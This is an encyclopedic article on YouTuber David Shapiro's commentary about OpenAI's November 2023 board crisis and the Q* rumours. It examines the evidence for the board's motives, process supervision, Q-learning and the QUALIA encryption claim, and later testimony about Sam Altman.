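# David Shapiro's commentary on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and Q*

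## Altman's firing, the Q* report and Shapiro's earlier forecast

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board. On the day of his return Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a discovery connected with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Speculation followed that the company was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. David Shapiro, an American YouTuber who commented on both stories, had already forecast AGI by September 2024.

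In a self-description that the research blog beSpacific reposted with one of his videos, Shapiro writes that he has tinkered with AI since 2009, used to run large-scale IT infrastructure, and quit his day job in early 2023 to do AI full time. Interview notes on Podbean call him an AI researcher, though his own account doesn't mention working at a major AI laboratory. His 2023 videos included one on writing a novel with ChatGPT (March) and one on whether a robot theme park like the one in the television series *Westworld* could be built (April), according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Artificial Intelligence Masterclass*. He also covered new research papers and news about OpenAI. His "heuristic imperatives" are three goals he wants AI systems to follow, which GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives* lists as reducing suffering, increasing prosperity and increasing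 understanding in the universe.

### How a nonprofit came to control OpenAI

In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written on the Monday of the crisis, Casey Newton recounts that the founders considered three structures in 2015. They saw no feasible way to start a government project, and they did not want a single for-profit company to own the superintelligence they hoped to build. They therefore chose a nonprofit and set out to raise $1 billion for it. Four years later, they had learned that even $1 billion would not pay for much training of large language models. They needed private investors, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit, much as the Mozilla Foundation owns the corporation behind the Firefox browser.

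The nonprofit's directors had final authority over OpenAI. They could hire and fire the chief executive, and the nonprofit's mission came before any duty to shareholders, according to *OpenAI*, a compilation of facts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted as thezvi that same Monday. OpenAI had warned investors that it might never turn a profit. The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision mattered financially because the company's agreements with Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which left the directors considerable room for judgment.

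Six people held these powers in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and that funded early research into the long-term dangers of AI. Newton thinks the board had shifted away from business after LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left it in March. Four of the six votes were enough to remove a chief executive, so the three outsiders needed only one insider, and Sutskever sided with them.

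### From the firing to the return

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learned on the night of Thursday 16 November that she was about to take over. The next afternoon, at 3:28 Eastern time according to thezvi's chronology, the board fired Altman on a video call that did not include Brockman. Microsoft got one minute's warning. The directors wrote in their public statement that, after a review, they had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered them in doing their job. They gave no other reason and no example. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned from the company in solidarity.

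Over the weekend, several people gave conflicting explanations for the firing. When employees asked Sutskever whether it was a coup, he said it was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on Saturday that the firing was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. But Lightcap was not on the board, and he was an ally of Altman's. Two days later he was the second signatory of a letter demanding Altman's return.

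Those pressing for Altman's return gave the directors until 5 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday to resign, then set another deadline on Sunday. On Sunday Altman came to the office at the invitation of Murati and other executives, and posted a picture of his visitor's pass. According to press reports that thezvi collected, the directors had agreed in principle to resign, but the talks stalled over who would replace them and whether they would have to issue a statement clearing Altman. Such a statement could have put them in legal danger because of what they had written on Friday.

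That night the board hired Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, who by then was trying to bring Altman back. Shear wrote that he had checked the reasoning behind the firing before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". His statement deserves more weight than Lightcap's denial because he had no obvious wish to hide a safety motive. He had spoken in favour of slowing AI development and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 50%. However, he did have an anxious workforce to reassure, and he added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. His wording also rules out only a specific disagreement, so the board may still have had a general loss of trust in Altman that was partly about safety.

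At 2:53 a.m. Eastern on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. At 8:15 Sutskever posted: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He then signed the staff letter, which called on every current director, himself included, to resign. The letter first had 505 signatures out of 770 employees, and later about 650. By mid-afternoon, Platformer reported, more than 95% of the staff had signed. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and Brockman and appointed two new lead independent directors. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

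The signatories made two complaints that bear on the board's motives. They wrote that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations despite many requests, and that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's legal purpose, which was not to protect a share price, but it was hard to tell employees this weeks before a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

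Late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco, already Wednesday on the east coast, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. Taylor would chair it, joined by the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at that stage, though Brockman went back to work at the company. The directors who had fired Altman had still not explained publicly what he had been less than candid about, though testimony on that point came later.

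### The Reuters report on Q*

Rumours of a hidden breakthrough predated the crisis. In September 2023 Jimmy Apples, an anonymous X account that posted rumours about OpenAI, claimed that AGI "has been achieved internally". About a week later Altman wrote much the same words in a Reddit comment, then edited it to say that he was obviously joking. When the board fired him two months afterwards, people revisited the claim. By the Monday, thezvi was recording speculation that secret advances, possibly involving a system called Gobi, had driven events in whole or in part, but noted "no concrete evidence of that". Jimmy Apples offered nothing that an outsider could check, and Altman's joke does not confirm the claim.

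On Wednesday 22 November, two anonymous people told Reuters that several staff researchers had written to the board before Altman's removal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Hetzner (2023) summarised the story for Fortune the next morning in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. The project, Q*, had reportedly produced a system that could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils. According to this account, the letter revived an old dispute over whether Altman was rushing to commercialize the technology. Reuters presented it as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances. Its reporters could not see a copy of the letter or verify what Q* could do.

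Grade-school arithmetic could be alarming from a neural network even though pocket calculators have done it for decades. Hetzner explains that a calculator follows fixed rules to a single answer, while a neural network learns patterns from data and produces what is probable. Meredith Whittaker, an AI expert quoted in the article, calls such models "probabilistic engines designed to spit out what seems plausible". If such a model reliably reached correct answers by itself, it might be doing something closer to reasoning. But the difficulty of the problems alone is weak evidence of a breakthrough. OpenAI had reported in March 2023 that GPT-4, then its best public model, scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school word problems. If Q* was an advance, it had to be in the method, or in how much a small system could do and how far it would improve with more computing power. Reuters' sources said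 researchers were optimistic about its future, but outsiders could only guess at the method from the name.

OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters. An early version of the Reuters story said Murati had told employees that the letter about Q* precipitated the board's actions, which would have been close to an official admission. In the version Hetzner summarised, she acknowledged that the project and a letter existed, in an internal memo sent after Reuters got in touch. Even that account came from one of the two anonymous sources. Lindsey Held Bolton, an OpenAI spokesperson, then told The Verge that Murati had informed staff what the media reports were about but "did not comment on the accuracy of the information". An anonymous source went further, telling The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that the company's research progress had played no part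 in the firing.

By the end of that week, two unnamed people had said there was a letter, and one unnamed person had said the board never received it. The existence of a project called Q* was better supported, because Bolton did not deny it in the statement. Only Reuters' sources linked the project to the firing, and their claim was hard to reconcile with what Lightcap and Shear had already said.

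One public remark seemed to support it. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in San Francisco, Altman said that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently "in the last couple of weeks", he had been in the room "when we sort of push the veil of ignorance back". thezvi dates the remark to 16 October, but this must be a slip, since the summit took place in mid-November. Hetzner dates it to the day before the firing. The later date makes the coincidence more striking, but Altman did not name Q*, and Hetzner says only that he "may have referenced" it. Altman was also trying to raise money, so he had ordinary reasons to talk like that.

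### The September 2024 forecast

Shapiro made his AGI forecast well before Q* was known outside OpenAI. The written record doesn't include his first statement of it. The closest match is the title of a video, "'AGI within 18 months' explained with a boatload of papers and projects", which the podcast directory Podm8 dates 24 May 2025.

That date does not establish when Shapiro released the original video. It comes from a podcast that reissues his videos as audio and describes itself as "a community-driven show", so it is not clearly his own. The podcast's dates are those of the reissues, and some episodes have more than one. His predictions for 2044, for example, are dated 24 May 2025 on one page of the directory and 24 April 2025 on another. My Podcast Data preserves the original release dates of some episodes, which show gaps of two years or more, as with the novel-writing video of March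 2023, reissued in July 2025.

Eighteen months before September 2024 is March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and shortly after Shapiro had gone full-time. A second video title, listed by AI Masterclass' *Artificial Intelligence Masterclass*, includes "AGI in 7 Months!" and mentions Sora, the video generator that OpenAI unveiled in mid-February 2024. If Shapiro made the video within days of that announcement, the deadline is again September 2024. Spring 2023 is therefore a good estimate for the origin of the forecast, but it is inferred from two titles, and the first would fit April about as well as March.

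It is harder to tell what he meant by AGI, because the title doesn't define it. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be highly autonomous and outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hetzner uses the term for AI that can surpass humans, without saying at what. Someone who requires only that a model match an average person on most written tasks could expect AGI years earlier than someone who applies the charter. Shapiro evidently had views on the question. One of his undated titles refers to three things that AI must be able to do before a "tipping point", and in another, from AI Masterclass, he dismisses the ARC-AGI challenge, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as "not actually a test for AGI". Neither title gives the standard he had in mind in the spring of 2023.

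His reasons are a little clearer. "A boatload of papers and projects" implies that so much relevant research was appearing, so quickly, that the remaining gaps would soon close. Another undated title, which speaks of "new paradigms every 3-6 months", suggests the same reasoning. Such an argument can be right about the pace of research but wrong about the date, because the number of papers published does not show how much work is left. The forecast also did not rely on inside knowledge of Q*, which the public first heard of some eight months after the video's probable date. When the board fired Altman, the forecast's deadline was about ten months away.

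## What Shapiro said in November 2023 about the board and Q*

Shapiro responded to the crisis in at least two videos. He made the first when Altman seemed to be leaving for Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to be breaking up, and the second just after Reuters reported on Q*. The written accounts of these videos are not transcripts, so they are better evidence of what he argued than of how sure he was.

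### "OpenAI is Imploding"

The first video, "OpenAI is Imploding - What does this mean for the future of AGI?", lasts 14 minutes. Podm8 dates it 4 April 2025 and AI Masterclass dates it 8 February 2026, but these are again reissue dates from the podcast, which an episode note on Audible describes as a "fan account". A web text credited to Shapiro (2024), *What Does OpenAI's Implosion Mean for AGI's Future?*, is better evidence of the original date. Its title and subject match the video's, and it discusses Altman's "departure to Microsoft" and the staff's support for his return. Shapiro therefore probably recorded the video between Monday 20 November, when Microsoft announced the hire, and late on Tuesday 21 November, when OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back.

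The text is almost certainly a machine-generated summary of the recording. It misspells Altman as "Alman" and praises the leadership of "Captain Peard", presumably Captain Picard of *Star Trek*.

According to this summary, Shapiro thought people had underrated Altman. He argued that building AGI takes someone with charisma and vision to attract and organise skilled people, as well as technical skill, and that the staff's demand for Altman's return suggested he was good at this. Shapiro also considered OpenAI's downfall almost inevitable. He expected its researchers to scatter to companies such as Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and saw this as an advantage because it would spread their experience across the industry. He believed that most of the research leading to AGI was already public, but that the last 10% of the expertise would belong to people with a record of building the most advanced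 models. He compared this with the industrialisation of India and China, where technical knowledge without hands-on experience had not prevented failures. He also thought it a mistake to entrust AGI to a single group.

The break-up Shapiro predicted didn't happen. It was a reasonable guess on the Monday, when nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, but in their letter they also gave their terms for staying. Shapiro seems to have treated a bargaining position as a sign of what the staff would do.

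The summary does not explain why the directors fired Altman. Its only remark about a director is that OpenAI kept its work closed under Sutskever's leadership, which concerns publication policy. Other episodes of the podcast discuss Altman and Sutskever, but My Podcast Data dates the originals to 2024: "Sam Altman WRECKS OpenAI" to May, and one praising Sutskever's new company to June. AI Masterclass lists "Should you cancel your OpenAI API account?" without an original date or a summary.

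### The Q* video in WinBuzzer's report

Shapiro titled the second video "OpenAI's Q* is the BIGGEST thing since Word2Vec... and possibly MUCH bigger", and added that "AGI is definitely near". The main account of it is Luke Jones's WinBuzzer article of 24 November 2023, "Is OpenAI's Q* AI Model a Threat to Humanity?". Jones doesn't give the video's title, but he describes Shapiro comparing Q* with Word2Vec, so it is very likely the same video. Reuters had published its story on 22 November, so Shapiro would have made the video within about two days of it.

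He also made a video called "What is Q*?", in which he speculates about how the system works, and another about a later Q* leak. AI Masterclass gives their titles but not their original dates or summaries.

According to Jones, Shapiro first argued that Q* was probably a real project and possibly a powerful one. He cited OpenAI's May publication on mathematical reasoning, the research backgrounds of Sutskever and Noam Brown, the mystery around Altman's firing, and the letter that Reuters had reported. He then named three abilities that Q* was rumoured to have: doing mathematics at a schoolchild's level, breaking a strong form of encryption, and evaluating and improving itself. He also pointed to the September claim about AGI by the X account Jimmy Apples. Jones says the account has an excellent record of predictions but doesn't list which were right and which were wrong.

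The article does not make clear what Shapiro thought about the board. Jones writes that the company's vague statements led "many" to think that Altman knew Q* had reached some level of general intelligence. He includes this in his list of Shapiro's points without saying whether Shapiro believed it, reported it or never mentioned it. Jones adds at the end that the suspected breakthroughs would explain Altman's firing and return, but that inference is his own. So there is no firm record that Shapiro attributed any motive to the directors.

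Jones also writes that OpenAI said Altman failed a "vibe check", but the board's statement doesn't contain that phrase. Further down, he attributes a similar phrase, "vibe shift", to Jimmy Apples. He leaves out the anonymous denial in The Verge, which Tech Newsday's "Is OpenAI's Q* Artificial General Intelligence?" (2023) had reported the day before.

### Process supervision, the best of the clues

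The May publication was a strong clue, and others noticed it too. Philip, who presents the YouTube channel AI Explained, based his own theory on it the same week in "Q* - Clues to the Puzzle?". He traces the work back to a 2021 paper in which OpenAI researchers had a language model write many solutions to each grade-school word problem, then trained a second model, a verifier, to pick out the ones most likely to be correct. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) slightly beat one with 175 billion and no verifier, a gain about equal to making the model 30 times larger.

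The weakness was that the researchers had trained the verifier only on whether the final answer was right, so it would learn to accept faulty reasoning that reached a correct answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by a method that fails for almost every other fraction.

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, including Sutskever, released in May 2023, used process supervision to deal with this. People marked each step of a solution as right, wrong or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. The SuperDataScience podcast episode on Q* (2023) calls these grade-school problems, but they came from MATH, a much harder collection of competition questions. The team used the labels to train a verifier that estimates the probability that each step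 is correct and multiplies the results, so one bad step can give a whole solution a low score. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2 give a score of about 0.16, while five steps at 0.9 give 0.59.

In the main test, a model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the team compared ways of choosing among them. The step-by-step verifier chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The gap widened as the number of solutions grew. Because the two verifiers were trained on different data, the team also ran a smaller comparison with matched data, and process supervision again did better. It led by about nine points on 224 new questions from physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, which suggests that the benefit was not confined to one set of problems.

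OpenAI therefore had a working method for improving mathematical reasoning, and its chief scientist had helped develop it. Lightman and colleagues called it a natural next step to train the solution-writing model itself against the verifier by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and deliberately left it out. Shapiro had good reason to think Q* was a real project along these lines. But he couldn't tell from the paper whether this training had worked, and the 78% depended on choosing from nearly two thousand attempts per problem.

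Brown's career suggested the same thing. At Meta he had worked on CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy by combining a language model with planning, and he joined OpenAI in July 2023. He wrote publicly that he wanted to make the reasoning methods used in games "truly general". He conceded that answers might then take a thousand times more computing, but argued that this would be acceptable for a new cancer drug. SuperDataScience quotes Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as calling Q* "OpenAI's attempt at planning" and saying the company had more or less hired Brown for that. All this is evidence of what OpenAI was trying to do, but not that it had succeeded.

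### What the name might have meant

Jones writes that Q* seems to combine two lines of work, one of them Q-learning, which he calls an OpenAI project that Sutskever worked on. Q-learning is much older than OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the mistake is Jones's or Shapiro's. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis, and DeepMind made it famous in 2013 by combining it with neural networks to play Atari games.

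The method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The bracket is the difference between the program's estimate after the last step and its earlier estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the program adds to the earlier estimate.

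Suppose a robot must go from room A to room B and then through a door worth 10 points. Every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trip, moving from A to B brings no reward and leads to a room whose estimate is still 0, so nothing changes. Going through the door raises the estimate for that action to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second trip, moving from A to B leads to a room whose estimate is now 5, so the estimate for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25.

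| Trips completed | Estimate for A to B | Estimate for B to door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Very many | 9 | 10 |

Updates spread backwards from the reward until even the first move has a sensible value. In textbooks, Q* means the values under the best possible behaviour, which here are 9 and 10. A senior researcher at another laboratory suggested to AI Explained that OpenAI might have used the name in this general sense.

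The idea could apply to mathematics. The situation would be the problem and the steps written so far, the action would be the next step, and the reward would come from a correct solution. It also fits process supervision, because maximising a product of step probabilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and Q-learning is a way to maximise sums. But a language model has vastly more possible next steps than a robot in two rooms has choices, so a neural network would have to estimate their values without trying most of them. Philip calls his own version of this analogy tenuous. The name also fits too many theories to support any one of them. Philip mentions a rival explanation from Peter Liu of Google DeepMind, who thought the star might refer to STaR, a technique in which a model writes out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains on those.

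### From school mathematics to AGI

On SuperDataScience, Jon Krohn gives the example of a cafeteria that starts with 23 apples, serves 20 at lunch and then buys 6 more. To work out how many remain, a model has to turn the story into operations, put them in order and carry the 3 left after lunch into the next step. A mistake at any point makes the answer wrong. Understanding AI's "The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project" quotes a report by the technology news site The Information that Q* could solve problems "that it hadn't seen before". If true, this was more important than the grade level of the problems, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a new problem.

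Mathematics also gives a machine a way to practise. In a talk that AI Explained plays, Andrej Karpathy describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first imitated strong human players and then surpassed them by playing against itself. This worked because a program can determine who has won a game immediately and with very little computation. A mathematical answer is similarly easy to check. In this limited sense, there was a reasonable basis for self-improvement, one of the three abilities on Shapiro's list.

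But Karpathy argued that language in general has no such test. Nobody can mark a business plan or a piece of advice as quickly as a sum, so success in mathematics was weak evidence about other intellectual work. Krohn, who defines AGI as a machine that could match or exceed people at any cognitive task, named another gap between people and the neural networks of 2023. People revise their understanding while they work on a problem, but those networks stopped learning when training ended.

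WinBuzzer argues more sweepingly that because mathematics underlies physics, chemistry, cryptography and formal logic, a model that can do mathematics may be on the way to general reasoning, and eventually to solving "all math". According to Jones, Shapiro found that prospect both exciting and frightening. But the argument uses "mathematics" in two senses. The mathematics that underlies physics is a vast body of theory, while Q* had reportedly managed only mathematics at a child's level. Hetzner claimed more cautiously that such a system "could potentially be the first step" towards AGI. One can agree with that and still see no reason for the "definitely" in Shapiro's title.

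### The comparison with Word2Vec

Word2Vec, which Google researchers published in 2013 (Jones says 2011), represents each word as a list of numbers. It learns the numbers by predicting which words occur near one another, so words used in similar ways end up with similar lists. The lists also capture some relationships between words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" usually gives a list closest to the one for "queen".

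According to Jones, Shapiro said that Word2Vec led directly to transformers, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, and that Q* might matter even more. Word2Vec helped make learned word representations standard in language research, but "directly" is too strong. Word2Vec gives "bank" the same numbers whether the sentence is about money or a river. A transformer adjusts those numbers to the surrounding words using attention, a mechanism that came out of research on machine translation.

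The comparison was also premature. Word2Vec earned its reputation because its creators published the method and the code, and other people found them useful for years. In November 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could use Q* or say what it was. The newsletter Synthedia wrote at the time that the biggest breakthroughs in generative AI had not been secrets. It added that OpenAI was seeking a higher valuation from investors and that talk of a mysterious advance would not hurt that effort, though it accepted that the talk could still be true.

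### The QUALIA letter and AES-192

Reuters had reported only the mathematics. The claim about encryption matches the QUALIA letter, an anonymous text posted on the message board 4chan, which also describes a system proposing changes to its own "brain". Jones lists code-breaking, as a rumour, among the points Shapiro stressed, and says that Shapiro relied on "several leaked documents". He doesn't say whether the letter was one of them or how far Shapiro believed it. Jones discusses the letter's contents at length in his own voice. He thinks the letter may be true but tells readers to take it with "a truckload of salt".

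AES-192 is a form of the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 2001. It scrambles data with a secret key of 192 binary digits, so there are 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57, possible keys. A machine that tried 10^18 keys every second would need roughly 2 × 10^32 years to try them all, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

The letter's writer claimed that the system had not tried keys one by one and that the researchers did not know how it had succeeded. If so, the system would have needed a mathematical shortcut. Cryptographers had looked for one for more than twenty years, and the best published attack on the full cipher under ordinary conditions reduced the work of trying every key by a factor of about five. Jones writes that people had expected only future quantum computers to break the cipher, but this overstates what quantum computers could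 do. The best known quantum search would still take about 2^96 steps, or some 2,500 years at the same impossible speed.

It was logically possible that everyone had missed a shortcut. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the Reuters story, in which the same system did grade-school math, and the letter included nothing that a cryptographer could test, such as the system's decryption of a message that strangers had encrypted. Jones gives two reasons for keeping an open mind. The first is that Meta's Llama model had leaked on 4chan, but people could verify that leak by downloading the model and running it. The second is that the letter made sense of the week's events, but so would a hoax by anyone who had followed the news.

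### A more cautious reading by AI Explained

Jones ends by recommending AI Explained for the technical details. Philip, who made its video on Q*, uses much the same clues to propose that Q* was an improved version of the process supervision work, combined with far more computing time for each answer. Besides the May paper and Brown's posts, he cites The Information's report that Sutskever had led the breakthrough and that Lukasz Kaiser had played a key role in a related project. Kaiser co-wrote the 2021 verifier paper and the 2017 paper that introduced transformers, and he had said in talks that teaching models to reason at length would be a major focus of the coming years.

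Philip was also wrong to take Reuters to mean that OpenAI was now "acing" tests like the one on which it had scored 78%. That score was on competition problems, while Reuters was describing grade-school ones. Still, he said which parts of his theory were guesses, admitted that he couldn't explain the name Q*, and allowed that he might be "completely wrong". He thought Q* was probably a big step for narrow fields such as mathematics but "in no way yet a solution for AGI".

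He also noted that OpenAI had denied that the letter about Q* led to the firing, and that plenty else had been going on at the company. His dating of the discovery also makes it a less likely cause. The Information had reported that Sutskever developed reservations about the technology in the months after the breakthrough, and that in July he set up a team to work on controlling very powerful AI. The breakthrough must then have come before July, at least four months before the board fired Altman, though a later demonstration could still have alarmed the directors.

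## What later testimony showed about the board's motives

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to establish why the old one had fired Altman. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted because trust between them and Altman had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

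That finding makes it unlikely that Q* was a motive, since alarm about a dangerous discovery would have been a concern about safety or pace. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public statement about Altman's lack of candour accurately gave their reasons, and that they had the authority to dismiss him. But it found that they had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

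The board that commissioned the review had already taken Altman back, so it had an interest in closing the matter. OpenAI released only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders cannot see the evidence behind the finding on safety. However, Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

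### Toner's account and the reporting of 2025

In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases resorted to "outright lying to the board". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to her, Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. She also said that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures and had lied to other directors to push her off the board. Toner had lost her seat because of the firing, so she was not a neutral witness. Taylor replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to the subject, and repeated WilmerHale's finding on safety.

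Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal added details in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. According to an extract the newspaper ran that March, Altman told the board that three contentious GPT-4 features had safety approval. Toner asked for proof and found that only one did. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed risky models before release, was responsible for these approvals. Hagey also reports that a director learned who owned the Startup Fund from a conversation overheard at a dinner party.

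### Sutskever's memo

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early funder, sued Altman and the company in 2024 for allegedly abandoning the nonprofit mission. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. According to a partial copy posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo before the firing. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

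Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey, but he confirmed her report that he had been waiting for the right moment. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, waiting until departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When he testified in person in May 2026, Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. The deposition describes a less organised process, in which one or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots, and he got most or all of them from Murati.

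Sutskever had checked very little of this material. According to the memo, for example, the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to several people named in the memo as witnesses, and he did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to do so. He testified that he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

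Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that his vested shares were worth $4 billion at the time of the firing. He had a strong financial reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of its chief executive more credible. But he had also founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence, and some of the memo concerned his own standing, including a complaint that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run.

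### The New Yorker and the trial

In April 2026, three weeks before Musk's case went to trial, The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that, according to Farrow, they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained internal memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that their documents included Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, so he too has an interest. But he left OpenAI at the end of 2020. If his notes date from his time there, the complaints about Altman's honesty are years older than the reports about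 Q*.

At the trial in Oakland, the jury watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati. Musk wanted Altman removed from OpenAI, and the company's lawyers argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor.

The most concrete charge concerned GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true, she answered "No", Peters reported for The Verge. Accounts of what happened next conflict. Toner said OpenAI released the model without the safety board's review and that Altman told the directors none was needed, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. But according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a weaker source, Murati heard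 a different story from the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and sent the model for review anyway. Sutskever didn't know whether the review took place, and admitted he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed a review, although his memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Murati's testimony is sworn, first-hand evidence that Altman misled her, but it is less clear that OpenAI released the model without review.

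Toner also testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, she repeated that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis, a director until 2023, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about not hearing of the launch. She has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, but her testimony agrees with Toner's on this point.

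Altman testified that he had held the controlling position in the Startup Fund temporarily. Lopatto reported that Altman was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and that giving the position to anyone else would have caused tax problems. Altman also said he had never received any money from the fund. This responds to the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but Toner's complaint was that the board didn't know he owned the fund.

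The attempt to remove Toner followed an October 2023 paper in which she and her co-authors mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman raised it with her because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. McCauley testified that Altman then lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Sutskever also objected to the paper, which he remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and said he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave.

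### Murati's two roles

Murati's complaints began more than a year before the firing. In a document dated 30 September 2022 and apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that constant panic and changing priorities were creating chaos, Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. In her recorded testimony, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", and she called her criticism "completely management related".

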